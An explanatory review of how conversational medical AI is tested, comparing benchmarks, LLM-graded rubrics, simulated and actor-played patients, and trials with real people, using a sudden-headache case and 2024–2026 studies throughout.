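# Testing conversational medical AI: benchmarks, prospective clinical trials, and trust observed over time

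## Conversational medical AI and the two ways of testing it

Conversational medical AI is software that discusses symptoms, diagnosis or treatment with a person. Today's systems are built on a large language model (LLM), which is trained on text and produces replies word by word. Some systems are for patients and others are for clinicians. The difference matters for testing because a patient alone at home usually lacks the training and colleagues that help a doctor catch a wrong answer.

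ChatGPT, OpenAI's general-purpose chatbot, is a patient-facing example. In July 2026 OpenAI opened a health feature to its US users, who can connect their medical records and Apple Health data for ChatGPT to use in its replies. OpenAI describes the feature as "supporting, not replacing" professional care in *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026). ChatGPT is not meant for diagnosis, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI makes Health in ChatGPT widely available, moving deeper into consumer health*.

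Doctors use OpenEvidence, a free app, to ask medical questions or talk through a case. More than half of US physicians use it regularly, the Miami Herald reported, and they used it for 30 million questions and consultations in a single month. Hospitals did not always plan this use. Executives at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, learned in a meeting with the app's makers that a third of their 9,000 doctors already used it regularly.

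### Use has run ahead of trials

KFF (2026), a US health-policy research organisation, surveyed 2,480 US adults in May 2026 and found that 29% used AI tools for health information at least once a month, up from 17% in June 2024. A month later, the Pew Research Center asked 3,488 US adults whether they used chatbots for any of eight health reasons. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports that 34% did so for at least one. A quarter of all adults used chatbots to work out what was causing their symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to go to a doctor. The two overall figures are not interchangeable, because KFF asked about frequency and Pew about any use, but both are around a third of adults.

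The worldwide numbers are OpenAI's own counts, and the company says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT health questions every week. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* gave the number as 230 million in January 2026. These totals include questions about fitness routines and wellness as well as symptoms, and OpenAI does not say how many of the conversations concern an illness that needs treatment.

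Some users act on the replies without seeing anyone else. In a February and March poll by KFF (2026), 58% of people who had used AI for physical health advice in the past year said they later followed up with a doctor or other provider. Many of the rest may not have needed to. But 14% of recent users told Gallup that AI information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a provider in the past 30 days. Gallup estimates that this represents about 14 million US adults. A survey cannot show how many of the skipped visits would have revealed a serious problem.

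It also cannot show whether the advice was right. Among Pew respondents who used chatbots for health information, 47% called the information extremely or very helpful, 48% called it somewhat helpful, and 5% rated it lower. People judge helpfulness by what they know at the time, so someone who has just been falsely reassured may well feel helped.

Trials have moved more slowly. At the end of 2023, very few clinical trials of medical AI of any kind had shown better outcomes than standard practice, according to *How Can the Clinical Aptitude of AI Assistants Be Assayed?* (Thirunavukarasu, 2023). Google's research system AMIE, which interviews patients by text chat and suggests diagnoses, was tested for several years on written cases and with actors before it was studied with real patients in a working clinic. *Exploring the feasibility of conversational diagnostic AI in a real-world clinical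 study* (Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam, 2026) describes that first clinic study, which had 100 participants.

### One headache, tested twice

Suppose a person at home gets a severe headache that reaches full strength within a minute. The cause is often harmless, but sometimes it is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed into the space around the brain that can kill within hours. Good advice must get a person with this kind of bleed to go to a hospital at once.

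Researchers usually test a model on such a case with a benchmark, a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, which doesn't affect any patient's care. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) wrote ten medical scenarios, including one about a subarachnoid haemorrhage. Three doctors revised each scenario until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the diagnoses they would consider, and the researchers merged these lists into a marking key.

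To test a model on its own, the researchers gave it the whole text and asked which health service the patient needed and which medical conditions were relevant. The choice of service was correct if it matched the three doctors' choice, and the list of conditions was correct if at least one of them appeared in the key. They gave each model each scenario 60 times because an LLM can answer the same text differently each time.

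A test like this costs little to run, and anyone can repeat it on next month's model. Thirunavukarasu, a critic of benchmarks, grants that it is also fair in one respect, because researchers can set doctors and models the same task and compare them directly. Its weakness is that people with medical training decided what went into the text, so the model starts with all the facts that point to a bleed.

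The person with the headache has to supply those facts. They may mention the stiff neck but forget to say how suddenly the pain came on, or ask only whether stress could be the cause. Bean and colleagues saw how much the advice can depend on what the person says, and on chance, in a randomised study where members of the public acted out the scenarios with a chatbot's help. Two participants described the haemorrhage in very similar messages, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other was correctly told to seek emergency care. Because the participants weren't ill, the bad advice hurt nobody, but the study also couldn't capture how people write and decide when they are frightened and in pain.

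Only a study with real patients can do that. In a prospective study, the researchers set the plan and measures before they see the patients. For the headache, they would decide who may take part, which version of the chatbot to use, what counts as a good result and when to check for it. A person with a real headache then describes it in their own words, reads the reply, and stays in bed or goes to hospital. Some weeks later, the researchers check the medical records to learn what the headache was and how the person fared. Because the measures were set beforehand, nobody can later pick the result that makes the chatbot look best.

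The AMIE study had this form. Patients chatted with the system before a clinic appointment while a physician watched live, ready to stop the conversation. Eight weeks after the visit, the researchers used the patients' charts to establish the final diagnosis. It was a feasibility study, a small early study of whether an intervention can run safely in real care, so it could not show whether the intervention improves health. It also took only patients with new, non-emergency complaints. Our headache sufferer would not have been eligible, and a cautious ethics board would probably have wanted such patients excluded. Researchers have the most difficulty entrusting an untested system with the cases in which its advice matters most.

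### What chance adds, and what to count

Following up patients shows what happened to them, but not what would have happened without the chatbot. To find that out, researchers need a randomised trial, a prospective study in which chance determines who gets the chatbot. For example, each person who seeks help for a sudden headache might have an even chance of being sent to it.

Comparing people who already use chatbots with people who do not would mislead, because the two groups differ in other ways. In the Pew survey, 44% of US adults under 30 use chatbots for health, against 17% of those aged 65 and over; the shares are 48% for people with upper incomes and 28% for people with lower ones. Headache sufferers who had consulted a chatbot would therefore tend to be younger and richer than those who had not, and would probably do better even if the chatbot were useless. Random assignment evens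 out such differences between the groups, including those nobody recorded. Thirunavukarasu adds that a trial also picks up unforeseen effects of the AI itself, such as those that arise when a chatbot becomes one more barrier between a patient and a doctor.

The comparator is what the group without the tested system receives. In the headache trial it could be a telephone helpline, a web search or whatever the person would have done anyway, and the choice changes what the result means. A chatbot might do worse than an experienced nurse on the telephone and still do better than nothing. For some users, the realistic alternative is no help at all. In KFF's survey from early 2026, 19% of those who had used AI for health gave the cost of seeing a provider as a major reason, and 18% said they had no regular provider or could not get an appointment.

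Researchers must also decide what to count. A process measure records how care was given, such as whether the chatbot asked how fast the pain came on or whether the doctor ordered a brain scan. A patient outcome is what happened to the patient, such as recovery, lasting disability or death. Process measures are quicker to collect, but they can mislead. A chatbot that sent everyone with a headache to hospital would have a perfect record of urgently referring people with brain bleeds, but it would also fill emergency departments with people who had migraines.

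Researchers express the uncertainty in any such count as a confidence interval, the range of true values compatible with the data at a stated level, usually 95%. Suppose 200 people in each group need emergency care, and 180 in the chatbot group and 170 in the comparator group reach hospital the same day. The chatbot is ahead by 5 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 1.5 points in the comparator's favour to about 11.5 points in the chatbot's. The chatbot could be a large help or slightly harmful, and a trial of this size is too small to show which. Opinion polls have the same kind of uncertainty. KFF's figure of 29% for monthly use has a margin of error of 3 points, so it is compatible with a true share from 26% to 32%.

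### Two open questions

Clinical-grade evidence for a conversational medical AI is evidence strong enough for a health service to base a decision on. Thirunavukarasu argued in 2023 that exam scores do not meet this standard, because nobody has validated them as stand-ins for clinical ability. Doctors pass exams too, but they also go through practical assessments and years of supervised work before they practise alone. Thirunavukarasu wrote that "no benchmark can replace RCTs" (randomised controlled trials), and that only well-designed trials in realistic conditions can justify using such systems in clinical care.

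Developers have relied on other evidence. For the models behind its July release, OpenAI cites scenarios and marking schemes that it developed with hundreds of physicians, and reports that every GPT-5.6 model beat GPT-5.5 on one such benchmark, HealthBench Professional. Physicians also tried out the health feature before launch. This evidence falls well short of Thirunavukarasu's standard, but meeting that standard takes a long time. Bean and colleagues collected their data between August and October 2024, using GPT-4o among other models, and published in February 2026. By that summer, ChatGPT was answering health questions with GPT-5.5 or GPT-5.6. It therefore matters how far one model's results apply to the next, and which parts of the evidence can safely come from faster methods than a trial.

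The other question is whether researchers can measure trust once or must follow it over repeated use. Trust here means a person's willingness to depend on a system when something is at stake. Most figures on trust in health chatbots come from a single point in time. In KFF's survey from early 2026, 69% of people who had used AI for physical health advice trusted it a great deal or a fair amount to provide reliable health information, compared with 18% of those who had not. A single survey cannot show whether using the tools builds trust or whether trusting people are more likely to try them. The level of trust is also hard to establish. Gallup, which allowed a neutral answer and asked only people who had used AI for health in the past 30 days, found that 33% trusted the information.

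Schaekermann and Karthikesalingam's team had patients fill in a questionnaire about their general attitudes to AI before the chat with AMIE, after it, and again after seeing the doctor. Attitudes became more positive after the chat and stayed that way. But all three measurements were taken around a single visit, with a physician watching. The person with the sudden headache may have had a year of good answers from the chatbot about colds and rashes, and may therefore believe it when it says to lie down in a dark room.

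## How medical benchmarks produce a score and what the score leaves out

In a medical benchmark, someone writes test items, the model replies to them, a person or a program marks each reply, and the researchers combine the marks into a score. The type of item determines which of the model's failures can lower that score. Bean and colleagues used written cases, while other benchmarks use exam questions, conversations or simulated patients.

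### Exam questions

For years the usual test of an LLM's medical knowledge was MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions in the style of the US Medical Licensing Examination. A typical item contains a one-paragraph description of a patient, a question about the diagnosis or the best next step, and four or five possible answers. The model picks one, a program checks it against the answer key, and the score is the percentage it gets right. The test set has 1,273 questions (Tu, Schaekermann and colleagues, 2025, *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence*). Marking requires no judgement, so any two laboratories will give the same answer the same mark.

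Multiple-choice options raise a model's score considerably. With four options, a model has a 25% chance of guessing correctly, and the list may prompt a diagnosis it would not otherwise have produced. Johri, Jeong and colleagues measured the effect in *An evaluation framework for clinical use of large language models*, using 2,000 written cases, 1,800 of them from MedQA. GPT-4 gave the correct diagnosis in 82.0% of cases with four options, but in only 48.6% without them.

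MedQA can no longer separate the best models. In September 2026, Darwin, a model from the makers of OpenEvidence, became the first to score 100%, as Bruce (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence's new model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*. Newer knowledge tests are becoming too easy as well. *InclusionMed* (2026), a project that audits and reruns medical benchmarks, excluded three such tests because the top three of eight models all scored at least 85 out of 100.

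A perfect score is good evidence that a model has the knowledge a licensing exam tests. But exam questions, like Bean and colleagues' written cases, give the model all the relevant facts at the start. This is still true when the questions are reworded to sound more natural. *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* describes a test in which researchers changed openings such as "A 15-year-old boy presents with" to "My brother, a 15-year-old", but kept the full history in the question. An exam score therefore doesn't show whether the model would have asked our headache sufferer how quickly the pain came on.

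### Conversations marked against a rubric

OpenAI's HealthBench, released in 2025, tests a model's free-text replies using 5,000 conversations between a model and either a member of the public or a health worker. Some conversations are synthetic, and others come from people trying to make models fail, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each conversation stops at a message from the user, and the tested model writes the next reply.

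Free text has no single right answer, so doctors wrote a rubric, or list of criteria, for each conversation. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares HealthBench with a Chinese benchmark, reports that HealthBench involved 262 physicians and has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation. Each criterion describes something the reply might do. It is worth up to 10 points if doctors want to see it and carries a penalty if they do not. A second LLM, the grader, reads the reply and decides which criteria it meets. A program adds up the points for those criteria, including penalties, and divides by the sum of all the positive points.

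Suppose the doctors wrote three criteria for the headache:

- +10 for telling the person to go to an emergency department now
- +5 for asking how quickly the pain reached full strength
- −6 for suggesting aspirin, which can make a bleed worse

A reply that sends the person to hospital but suggests an aspirin on the way meets the first and last criteria. It scores (10 − 6)/15, or about 27%. A reply that asks about the onset and does nothing else scores 5/15, or 33%. The second reply scores higher, even though it leaves someone with a possible brain bleed at home. *ClinConsensus* calls this kind of scoring compensatory, because good points can offset bad ones, and uses a threshold in its own benchmark instead.

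Averaging over many conversations can hide harm in a similar way. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a health model trained to stop leaving out things that the rubrics required. The model's average on HealthBench Professional, a later benchmark in the same family, rose from 0.503 to 0.601. But on a subset of cases where the replies had got worse, the score fell by 0.252, and the developers discarded that round of training.

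Most of the points that model originally lost were for omissions, which suggests that a longer reply will often score better. HealthBench Professional therefore adjusts its scores for length. The same tendency complicates comparisons with doctors. OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models GPT-4.1 and o3 outscored physicians' replies on HealthBench, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. A doctor who wrote only "go to A&E now" would have given the headache sufferer the most important advice but still missed a third of the points in the example above.

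### What late-2026 models score

The original HealthBench is now of little use for ranking models. *InclusionMed* tested eight models on it and found their scores too close together, with a standard deviation of 4 points or less. OpenAI has since released more specialised benchmarks, including one it built with more than 80 mental health experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026). HealthBench Professional consists of clinicians' own conversations with a model, and its makers selected 525 cases from 15,079 conversations, according to *MDIA* (2026). Replies written by physicians scored 43.7 out of 100 on that test, according to Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional*.

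In 2026, *InclusionMed* tested 22 models on HealthBench Professional, with eight replies per case. It published scores by type of task for the ten models that ranked highest across its five benchmarks. Five of those ten models appear here.

| Model | Patient communication | Clinical decisions | Safety and ethics | Medical calculation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82.0 | 63.6 | 62.5 | 56.3 |
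| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.8 | 59.5 | 58.9 | 48.4 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.4 | 57.5 | 48.4 | 51.1 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 64.4 | 52.8 | 51.0 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 61.4 | 51.2 | 21.0 | 42.6 |
| Median of the ten | 69.1 | 55.5 | 48.8 | 47.0 |

All ten models did better at patient communication than at clinical decisions. This result calls for some caution because the five benchmarks together contain only 32 communication tasks, and the questions in HealthBench Professional come from clinicians. None of the five is mainly about helping patients. *InclusionMed* started with 388 candidate benchmarks and found no suitable patient-facing one that it could rerun and that still showed differences between the models.

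On the individual criteria, the models were weakest at gathering and clarifying information, which matters more for the headache. They met a median of 66.1% of the weighted criteria in this group, the lowest of eight groups, compared with 72.4% for medical accuracy. It was the worst group for seven of the ten models. Even these figures only partly measure how well a model asks questions, because the test ends after one reply. A model can earn points for asking when the pain began, but nobody answers, so the benchmark cannot record what the model would have done with the answer.

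### Can one model mark another?

An LLM grader can mark thousands of replies overnight, but it is harder to establish whether the marks are right, because doctors sometimes disagree on them too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors. At least two doctors had judged each reply against the same criterion, and they were split in 22.5% of cases. Disagreement was highest on whether a reply had sought missing context (30.0%), followed by emergency referrals (25.8%), both of which are central to the headache case.

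GPT-4.1, the original grader, agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Its macro-F1 was 0.709, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Unlike plain agreement, macro-F1 gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" verdicts. Physicians chose "met" in 77% of their judgements, so a grader that always said "met" would agree with them 77% of the time while missing every unmet criterion. *MAM-AI* (2026), a paper on an assistant for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, therefore measured how often each candidate grader identified the criteria that physicians had marked as unmet.

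The score for a single conversation can vary a lot depending on the grader. In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of HealthBench, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of criteria, and their scores for the same reply differed by 0.235 on average, where the maximum score is 1. Random differences like these largely cancel out over 5,000 conversations. A grader that is consistently too lenient is a bigger problem because it raises the average score.

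The evidence on how much the grader matters is mixed. In *MedRealMM* (2026), a benchmark of Chinese online consultations, the average scores a model received from three graders, each from a different company, were within 3% of each other. On another benchmark, WellnessBench, changing the grader moved the pass rates of three out of four models by 9 to 22 percentage points, according to *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026). Researchers can't correct for leniency by subtracting a fixed amount, because a grader's leniency can depend on the type of criterion. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that Gemma-4-31B was more lenient than GPT-4.1 on criteria written for one conversation, but stricter on general criteria that apply to many. It is safest to compare only scores from the same grader.

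OpenAI also has a commercial interest in the scores, since it wrote HealthBench, supplies the grader and sells some of the models on the leaderboard. *MDIA* warns of this conflict of interest. *JHealthBench-L* partly addresses it by also reporting a model's rank under a second grader when the model and the main grader come from the same developer.

### Simulated consultations

CRAFT-MD, developed by Johri and colleagues, tests whether a model can obtain the facts for itself by having it question a second AI model that plays the patient. The simulated patient has the full written case and answers in everyday language. The tested model asks about symptoms, medicines, and personal and family medical history until it is confident of a diagnosis, which a third model compares with the correct one. Medical experts check a sample of the conversations.

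GPT-4's accuracy with four answer options fell from 82.0% on the written cases to 62.7% in dialogue. Without options, it fell from 48.6% to 26.4%. Some of the loss came from difficulty combining answers scattered through the conversation. When the researchers condensed each conversation into one paragraph, accuracy with options rose to 66.9%, recovering about 4 of the 19 lost points. Most of the remaining loss probably occurred because the necessary facts never came up in the conversation.

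Models newer than GPT-4 show the same pattern. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated encounters. The model starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and complaint, and can then question the patient or order tests for up to 50 turns. All seven models were 25 to 37 percentage points less accurate in these encounters than when given the complete case. GPT-6 Luna had the highest accuracy on complete cases, at 83.9%, but reached 47.4% in the encounters.

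The researchers then gave every model the conversations conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer, and asked for a diagnosis. Llama 4 Scout's accuracy rose from 23.6% to 48.0%, which suggests that its own interviews had often missed facts it could have used to reach the right diagnosis.

The size of the gap is specific to this set-up. The seven models were mostly lighter ones and included none of the leading models in the table above. The complete cases included test results that can point straight to the diagnosis. In the encounters, the simulated patient volunteered nothing, and any test that the original doctors had not ordered came back as unavailable, even if it was a sensible one to order. Real patients often mention useful things unprompted, but they also misremember and contradict themselves, unlike a simulated patient that follows a script. *MedRoundsQA* (2026) varied how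 its simulated patients communicated and found that the accuracy of fifteen LLMs changed with the patient's education and fluency.

### AMIE and the patient actors

Google's researchers used human actors to test AMIE, the system later used in the clinic study. Their method comes from the objective structured clinical examination, in which medical students interview actors and examiners mark the students against a checklist. In the first study, Tu and colleagues compared AMIE with 20 primary care doctors on 159 scenarios. Actors played each scenario twice by text chat, once with AMIE and once with a doctor, in random order and without knowing which was which. Specialists then rated the consultations, also without knowing which were AMIE's.

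AMIE's diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialists rated it higher on 30 of 32 measures and the actors on 25 of 26, including measures of empathy. The researchers also had AMIE diagnose patients from the doctors' conversations, and it did about as well as it had from its own. They concluded that AMIE was roughly as good as the doctors at collecting information and better at interpreting it.

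This result appears to conflict with *MedRoundsQA*, where resident physicians were nearly twice as accurate as the models and needed fewer turns. AMIE's special training in diagnostic dialogue may explain part of the difference. The chat format may also have contributed, because the doctors in the AMIE study were not used to consulting that way and could not see or hear the patient. The cases were also unlike those in ordinary primary care, much of which consists of ruling disease out. Only ten of the 159 scenarios were designed mainly around people with no new disease of concern, so a system that found illness too readily would have lost few points.

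The second study, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (Palepu, Liévin and colleagues, 2025), extended the test to treatment over time. AMIE and 21 primary care doctors each handled 100 scenarios over three visits, usually about two days apart. *Nature* published the study in 2026 as *Towards conversational artificial intelligence for disease management*. In the 2025 version, specialists judged 88% of AMIE's plans appropriate after the first visit, compared with 74% of the doctors' plans, but the difference was no longer statistically significant at the later visits. But specialists found AMIE's treatment recommendations precise enough in 90% to 94% of cases, depending on the visit, compared with 67% to 70% for the doctors.

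The design suited AMIE in one respect. The researchers built the scenarios around published clinical guidelines and gave both AMIE and the doctors a library of 627 guideline documents. AMIE could work through hundreds of pages in about a minute, which no doctor can do during a chat. That is a real advantage, but it might matter less in a clinic, where the difficulty is often that a patient does not fit the guideline.

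The scripts also fixed in advance each patient's condition at the next visit, including their response to treatment, so a poor plan at the first visit could not make the patient worse at the second. The actors could not show whether a real patient would have collected the prescription, taken the tablets or come back.

### Tasks inside a clinic

Actor studies leave out most of the work around a consultation, such as finding old results and entering orders. Some newer benchmarks simulate this work. PhysicianBench, one of the five benchmarks in *InclusionMed*, gives a model 100 cases in a mock electronic record system, where the model must look up information, act on it and document its actions. A case counts as completed only if the model passes every checkpoint. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62% of the cases and GPT-6 Astra 46%. GPT-6 Astra scored higher in all four columns of the table above,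 so answering a clinician's question and carrying out the work evidently take different skills.

CHI-Bench covers US healthcare administration, such as getting an insurer's approval for a treatment. The best models completed about 25% of its tasks. Neither benchmark tests what happens when a nurse is too busy to read the model's note or a doctor overrules the model.

### Leaked test items

LLMs learn from huge amounts of public text, which can include benchmark questions and their answers, so a high score may partly reflect memorization. Johri and colleagues used a detection program to look for their cases in GPT-4's training data and found no overlap, but the program can miss leaks, and nobody knows how many. As a further check, they included 100 newly written skin cases that had never been public.

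Leakage could also affect the comparison between written cases and dialogue. The case reports in Hx2Dx date from 1992 to 2026, and Ravenda and colleagues acknowledge that models may have seen some of them in training. A model might recognise a complete case and recall the published diagnosis, but it is less likely to recognise the case from one sentence and a few answers. Lost recall could therefore explain part of the drop in scores in dialogue. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because the weaker models gained so much from a better interviewer's conversations.

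Keeping test items secret helps keep them out of models' training data, but it also prevents outsiders from checking them. *InclusionMed* adapted its private set of 312 diagnostic cases from published reports, so even these may partly overlap with a model's training data. Outsiders also cannot rerun many existing benchmarks; only 104 of the project's 388 candidates came with enough material to do so.

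### What a score can support

Benchmarks can test models at a speed and scale that no study of patients can match. CRAFT-MD can run 10,000 conversations in two to three days, plus about 16 hours of expert checking. Johri and colleagues estimate that the same work would take about 1,150 hours with human actors and markers. In *InclusionMed*, an average task cost about 6 US cents with GPT-5.6 Luna and $4.12 with Claude Fable 5.1. At these prices, researchers can afford to compare 22 models on identical cases and rerun the test after each update.

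Benchmarks are the only acceptable way to start testing a chatbot on rare emergencies, which the AMIE clinic study excluded. A benchmark can present the same case of bleeding around the brain hundreds of times, varying whether the patient has a stiff neck, without harming anyone.

Such tests can support the claim that one model answers a particular set of items better than another, if the grader and settings are the same. They can also show where a model is weak, as the figures on information gathering do. Low scores are often more informative than high ones. A model that misses the bleed when given every fact is unlikely to catch it from a frightened person's partial account, so a low score is a good reason to stop before involving any patients.

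If a model scores 60 on HealthBench Professional, its replies earned on average about 60% of the available points after an adjustment for length. The score is not the percentage of replies that were safe, and it cannot be converted into a number of patients correctly advised. A claim that a system outperforms doctors holds only for the conditions of the test, such as text chat with actors. No benchmark score can show that patients recover sooner or that fewer of them die, because the test ends before anyone acts on the advice. Bean and colleagues tested whether a model's good scores predict good decisions by its users.

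## What changes when people use the model

Bean and colleagues recruited 1,298 adults in the UK and gave each of them one or two of the ten written scenarios. Participants imagined that they were the patient. Each scenario described symptoms, lifestyle and past illnesses, including irrelevant details, so participants had to work out what mattered. They then answered the same two questions as the models, about the right health service and the relevant conditions.

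The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each chatted with a different LLM: GPT-4o, Llama 3, or Command R+, which searched the internet before replying. The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, which for most people was a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The study therefore compared chatbots with ordinary web searching rather than with no help. Each group produced 600 answers. The researchers registered their design and analysis in advance, except for the tests of the models alone, which they added later.

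### Where the right answer got lost

When given the full text of a case, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time on average. When participants described the case in their own words, the same models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations. Fewer than 34.5% of participants' final answers included one.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
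| Model alone named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentioned one in conversation | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant named one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone chose the right service | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant chose the right service | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

On average, accuracy fell by about 26 percentage points because the model never mentioned a relevant condition in the conversation, and by at least another 34 because the participant left a relevant condition the model had mentioned out of the answer. Command R+ did worst alone and best in conversation, but the differences between the models in conversation are small enough to be due to chance.

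The control group was more likely than the people with chatbots to name a relevant condition, and did so in a little under half of its answers. Its odds of naming one, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, were 1.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.45 to 2.13). The control group was also more likely to name one of the "red flag" conditions, the serious possibilities that the doctors had listed separately.

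The scoring may exaggerate the drop from model to person. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched, and wrong guesses were not penalised, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants who used an LLM named only 1.33 conditions on average, while a model can easily name more. But the control group was scored the same way and still scored higher than the chatbot users.

### Choosing where to go

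Someone with a brain bleed needs to go to hospital, whether or not they can name the condition. None of the chatbot groups differed significantly from the control group in how often participants chose the right service. Across all four groups, they chose correctly 43.0% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. All four groups tended to choose less urgent care than the doctors thought necessary.

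Despite a result like this, a chatbot could have helped or harmed a few people in every hundred. With 600 answers per group, the margin of error on the difference between two groups is at least 5 or 6 percentage points, so the study could have missed an effect that small.

The models could also help less with this choice, because even with the full text they chose the right service only 56.3% of the time. Llama 3 alone was not significantly better than the people using it. *Accuracy of online symptom assessment applications, large language models, and laypeople* (Kopka, von Kalckreuth and Feufel, 2025) reviewed 19 studies of how well people and software judge the urgency of symptoms and found a similarly narrow gap. Accuracy ranged from 57.8% to 76.0% for LLMs and from 47.3% to 62.4% for laypeople. Better conversations alone would have improved participants' choices only modestly, because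 the models' own judgement of urgency was often wrong.

In the Oxford study, more than half of the chatbot users chose the wrong service, as did more than half of the people who used their normal sources. Rebecca Payne, the GP who led the medical side of the study, warned in a statement from Bangor University that asking an LLM about symptoms "can be dangerous", but the study doesn't show that chatbots are more dangerous than a web search.

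### What went wrong in the conversations

To find out why so much was lost, Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information that the model needed. Seven of these participants mentioned more symptoms later, either unprompted or because the model asked, and the other nine never did. One person seems to have held back a symptom on purpose to check whether the model's suggestions would fit it.

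The models also made mistakes. In two conversations, the model started with a correct suggestion and then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail. In two others, it gave too much weight to a single term that was not central to the case, such as "Saudi Arabia". In one conversation, it gave a user in Britain both an incomplete US phone number and the Australian emergency number. Some participants noticed that the model was going wrong and redirected it.

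The researchers present the two headache conversations, in which similar messages led to opposite advice, as an example of how sensitive LLMs are to small changes in wording. But Lumley (2026), a biostatistician, points out in *Medical chatbots* that the participant who was correctly sent for emergency care had stressed how suddenly the headache began, while the other had not mentioned it. This difference was a good reason to give them different advice. The model's mistake was not asking the second person how the headache started.

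Lumley accepts that it may seem unfair to blame a chatbot for facts it never received, but argues that doctors are trained to ask for them. Those questions matter a great deal to diagnosis. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) cites an older outpatient study of 80 new patients. In 66 of them, the diagnosis doctors made after reading the referral letter and taking a history matched the one finally accepted.

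Even when a model suggested the right condition, participants had trouble recognising it. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of these were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than picking from the model's suggestions at random. One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

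Kopka, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, tested this last step separately. They showed 600 people in Germany a case that a real patient had written while deciding whether to seek care. Participants chose between emergency care, a doctor's appointment and self-care, then read advice from either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-checking app, and chose again. The researchers had obtained the advice beforehand by giving the software the full case, so participants didn't have to describe any symptoms and couldn't leave information out.

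ChatGPT's advice made no difference to laypeople's accuracy, with 54.8% of their choices correct before reading it and 54.2% afterwards. Ada's advice raised accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, so software can help in at least some circumstances. Ada's advice may have been more accurate or easier to use, but the trial doesn't establish why it helped more. In separate interviews with 24 people, some felt overwhelmed by the amount of information, and some wanted to know how certain the system was.

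Some of the Oxford researchers (Payne, Bean and colleagues, 2026) describe the problem in *AI in primary care* as a failure of communication between person and machine, and conclude that LLMs are best used for now as secretaries that write notes and summarise records. The transcripts support their description of the problem, but the experiment did not include any secretarial work, so we cannot tell from it whether LLMs are safer in that role.

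### Did benchmarks predict the result?

Bean and colleagues also checked whether developers could have foreseen these failures from standard tests. They selected 236 questions from the licensing-exam benchmark MedQA that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios. For each scenario, they compared a model's score on the matching questions with the accuracy of the people who had used that model.

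The models' exam scores were higher than participants' accuracy at choosing a service and naming conditions in 56 of 60 comparisons, which is unsurprising for multiple-choice questions. The two were also largely uncorrelated across topics, so a model's score on a topic was a poor guide to how well people would do on it. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users' answers were right.

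Simulated patients were little better as predictors of the results. The researchers reran the experiment with GPT-4o in place of the human participants, using instructions adapted from earlier work with AI patients. The simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of conversations, far more often than people did, and chose the right service in 57.3%.

The simulated users were also much too uniform. The researchers ran each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario ten times, and in 26 of them the simulated user chose the right service either every time or never. When simulated users did 10 percentage points better at choosing a service in one scenario than in another, real people typically did only 2 to 3 points better. For naming conditions, the two groups' scores were unrelated.

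These comparisons are strong evidence that exam scores and simulations overstate how well people will do with a model. They are weaker evidence that such tests are uninformative, because each model had only ten scenarios to compare. Some exam scores also rest on very few questions, including ten on subarachnoid haemorrhage and six on tinnitus, and chance errors in such small sets can hide a real correlation. Three models are too few to establish whether the one with the best benchmark score would also be the best to give to the public.

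The simulated users all came from one model with one set of instructions, and they lacked the variety of patients in MedRoundsQA. A more realistic simulation might match real users more closely, but researchers would still have to compare it with real people before relying on it.

### Would real symptoms or newer models change the result?

The experiment was well run in most respects. The researchers had to replace 98 participants whose chatbot failed to respond because of technical faults, but dropouts were spread fairly evenly across the groups. The more serious doubts are about how far the findings apply to other people, illnesses and models.

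The participants were not ill, and they received £2.25 for taking part. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* (2026), which analyses some of the same conversations, acknowledges that the low stakes may have dampened people's emotional responses. This could have biased the results in either direction, because a person in pain has more reason to read the reply carefully but may also panic. Participants also had a clear description of their symptoms, written with doctors' help, whereas real patients have to notice the symptoms themselves. *How sensitive do we want AI to be?* also argues for studying ordinary models, which may represent most users' experience better than a specially trained system such as AMIE.

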